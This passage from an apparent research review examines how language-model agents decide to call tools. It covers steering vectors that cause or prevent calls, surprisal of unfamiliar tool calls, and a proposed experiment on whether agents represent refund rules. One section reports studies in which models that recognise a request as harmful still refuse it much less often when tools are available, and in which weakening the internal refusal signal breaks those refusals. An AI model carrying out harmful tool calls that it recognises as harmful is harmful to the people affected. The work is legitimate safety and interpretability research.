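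On 200 further pairs, adding this vector made the model start a call for every "discuss" type of request, and subtracting it prevented every call for the "write" type. The same direction worked in quite different settings:

| Setting | Calls prevented by subtracting (%) | Calls caused by adding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, database queries and email | 100 | 100 |
| Long customer-service conversations with 16–43 tools | 36.7 | 70.0 |
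| Requests with no explicit instruction to act | 93.1 | Not tested |

For the first row, the researchers adjusted the vector's length to each new domain but kept its direction. Random vectors of the same length had no effect in the new domains and almost none in the long conversations. Vectors found in the same way also worked in six other models, though less well in Granite-3.3-8B, where subtracting the vector prevented only 35.5% of tool calls on requests that didn't include an instruction to act.

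Transfer this broad could come from a general habit of calling tools rather than a norm about when to use them. Gong and colleagues found signs of such a habit when they removed parts of the prompt. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B started a tool call. The neutral requests used verbs such as "consider" and "handle".

| Prompt contains | Neutral request | "Discuss" type of request |
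|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool definition and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and call format | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool definition | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The model almost always started a tool call when the prompt contained only instructions for formatting one, even though no tool was defined. Adding a tool definition and role instructions made the decision to call depend on the request, although replacing the definition with text of the same length had part of the same effect. The researchers traced the decision not to call to internal features that were more active for "discuss" requests and counteracted the tendency to call. Switching off five of these features raised the call rate for those requests from zero to 25.5%.

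Gong and colleagues did not check whether the calls used the right tool or valid arguments. Their vector measures how inclined a model is to call some tool. If the vector made a refund agent issue a refund after a failed eligibility check, it would override the norm rather than improve the agent's understanding of it.

### Harm that the model represents but does not refuse

A model may call a tool even when it internally represents the fact that should stop it. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on harmful requests, first in plain conversation and then in steps leading up to tool use. The table shows the percentage of requests refused by the models whose refusal rates dropped the most and the least overall.

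| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| System prompt for an agent, no tools | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| Tools visible, but told to reply in text | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Told to call the tool | 9.6 | 78.0 |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference, but all eight models refused less often when shown the tools. The researchers used another model to judge refusals in conversation and a program to check for the harmful call when tools were present, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

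Probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but at the same measured level of harmfulness, models were much less likely to refuse with tools than in conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools affect how a model turns perceived harm into refusal more than they affect whether it perceives the harm. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal was weaker in most models when tools were available.

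Their interventions support this conclusion. Weakening the internal refusal signal disrupted refusals with tools sooner than refusals in conversation. The researchers also identified the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting. In all seven models tested this way, switching off a setting's own neurons weakened its harm signal more than switching off the other setting's neurons did. The two settings therefore rely on partly different neurons. This second experiment didn't measure refusals, so it doesn't show how much the difference in neurons contributes to the gap.

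### How improbable an unfamiliar call is

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, measured a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. They compared two ways for Qwen3.5-4B to save and retrieve notes, ordinary shell commands that write and read files, and six dedicated memory tools from an earlier system. For each correct call, they calculated the average surprisal of its n tokens:

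S = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | everything before it).

A call to which the model assigns a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less probable calls have higher surprisal. The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms.

Renaming the shell tool from shell_command to the invented name tool_kappa changed the surprisal of the calls by at most 0.013 nats per token, or about 1% in a typical token's probability. The prompt documented the tool under its new name, and the commands inside the calls stayed the same. The model's predictions therefore didn't depend strongly on the old name, but the test doesn't show whether the model would have adapted to a change in what the tool did.

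The dedicated memory tools, written in their own call format, were more surprising than the shell commands. Luo and colleagues split each difference between the tool-name tokens and the rest of the call, then repeated the measurement with the memory tools written in the model's usual format. All figures are in nats per token.

| Action | Difference, tools' own format | Part due to names | Difference, usual format | Part due to names |
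|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.166 | 0.118 |
| Retrieve | 0.398 | 0.022 | 0.484 | 0.193 |
| Revise | 0.020 | 0.038 | −0.007 | 0.066 |
| Remove | 0.062 | 0.165 | −0.017 | 0.234 |

In the tools' own format, names explain almost none of the difference for storing and retrieving, the operations where it is largest. In the usual format, they explain about 71% of it for storing and 40% for retrieving. For revising and removing, the names made the memory tools more surprising, but the rest of the call offset some or all of that effect. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model favours the file operation itself and not its name, but this is too simple an account of the results in the usual format.

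For storing in the usual format, a typical token of a memory tool's name had a probability of about 0.2%, compared with about 81% for tool_kappa. The prompt described all six tools, although Luo and colleagues call the memory tools' names undocumented. Documenting a name is therefore not enough to make it probable. The model may have been predicting a shell command at that point, but removing the shell tool's documentation did not make the other names much more probable.

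Such expectations can affect later training, because reinforcement learning can reward only the calls a model makes. During training with the dedicated tools, the model tried to use them in 53 of 261,941 responses, and 49 of those attempts were malformed. A different training recipe did teach it to use them, so a low initial probability makes learning harder but doesn't prevent it.

### A represented norm or a represented habit

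A habit can be as easy to detect in an agent's internal states, and to steer, as a norm. If an agent always enters refunds in cents, some internal state produces that behaviour, and a researcher might find that state and reverse it. To represent the norm about units, the state would have to change with the documented unit but not with the tool's name, which is the same criterion that applies to the agent's calls. It should also control the amount the agent enters.

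None of the four studies establishes all of this for any tool-use norm. Wu and colleagues come closest on names, since their probes worked across two sets of anonymous labels, but they studied which tool a model would choose rather than a rule for using it. Gong and colleagues' direction controls behaviour across many tools, but it tracks readiness to call a tool, not whether the call is allowed. Rodríguez and colleagues study the refusal of harmful requests, which is closer to a norm, and find that the relevant fact can be present without having its usual effect. Luo and colleagues' probabilities show what the model is likely to write, which could come from either a norm or a habit.

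A more direct experiment would start with familiar tools, some documented in cents and others in dollars. The researcher would find a signal that distinguishes the units, fix its direction, layer and strength, and then test it on renamed tools, unseen tools and familiar tools whose unit had changed. The last case matters most because the model's habit conflicts with the documentation.

| Signal when the unit changes to dollars | Effect of steering on the amount | Likely explanation |
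|---|---|---|
| Changes to dollars | Converts it correctly | The agent represents the documented unit and can use it |
| Changes to dollars | None | The information is present, but this signal doesn't control the call |
| Stays at cents | Converts it correctly | The signal controls the call but is tied to the familiar tool |
| Stays at cents | None | The signal was specific to the original tools or prompts |

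The researcher should test the vector on many amounts, to rule out that it merely favours particular digits. A vector that represents the unit should turn 2500 into 25 for one customer and 4000 into 40 for another. The researcher should also check the agent's unsteered calls, which show whether it acts on the unit it represents.

The same design could test the eligibility rule, but a vector that stops refunds after a failed check might only make the agent reluctant to call any tool. The researcher should therefore compare the vector with Gong and colleagues' direction and check that the steered agent can still look up an order. Steering towards "eligible" should permit the refund without causing unrelated calls.

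It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment in full. Outside researchers could run it on open models, which all four studies used, but for most proprietary models only the developer has the necessary access.
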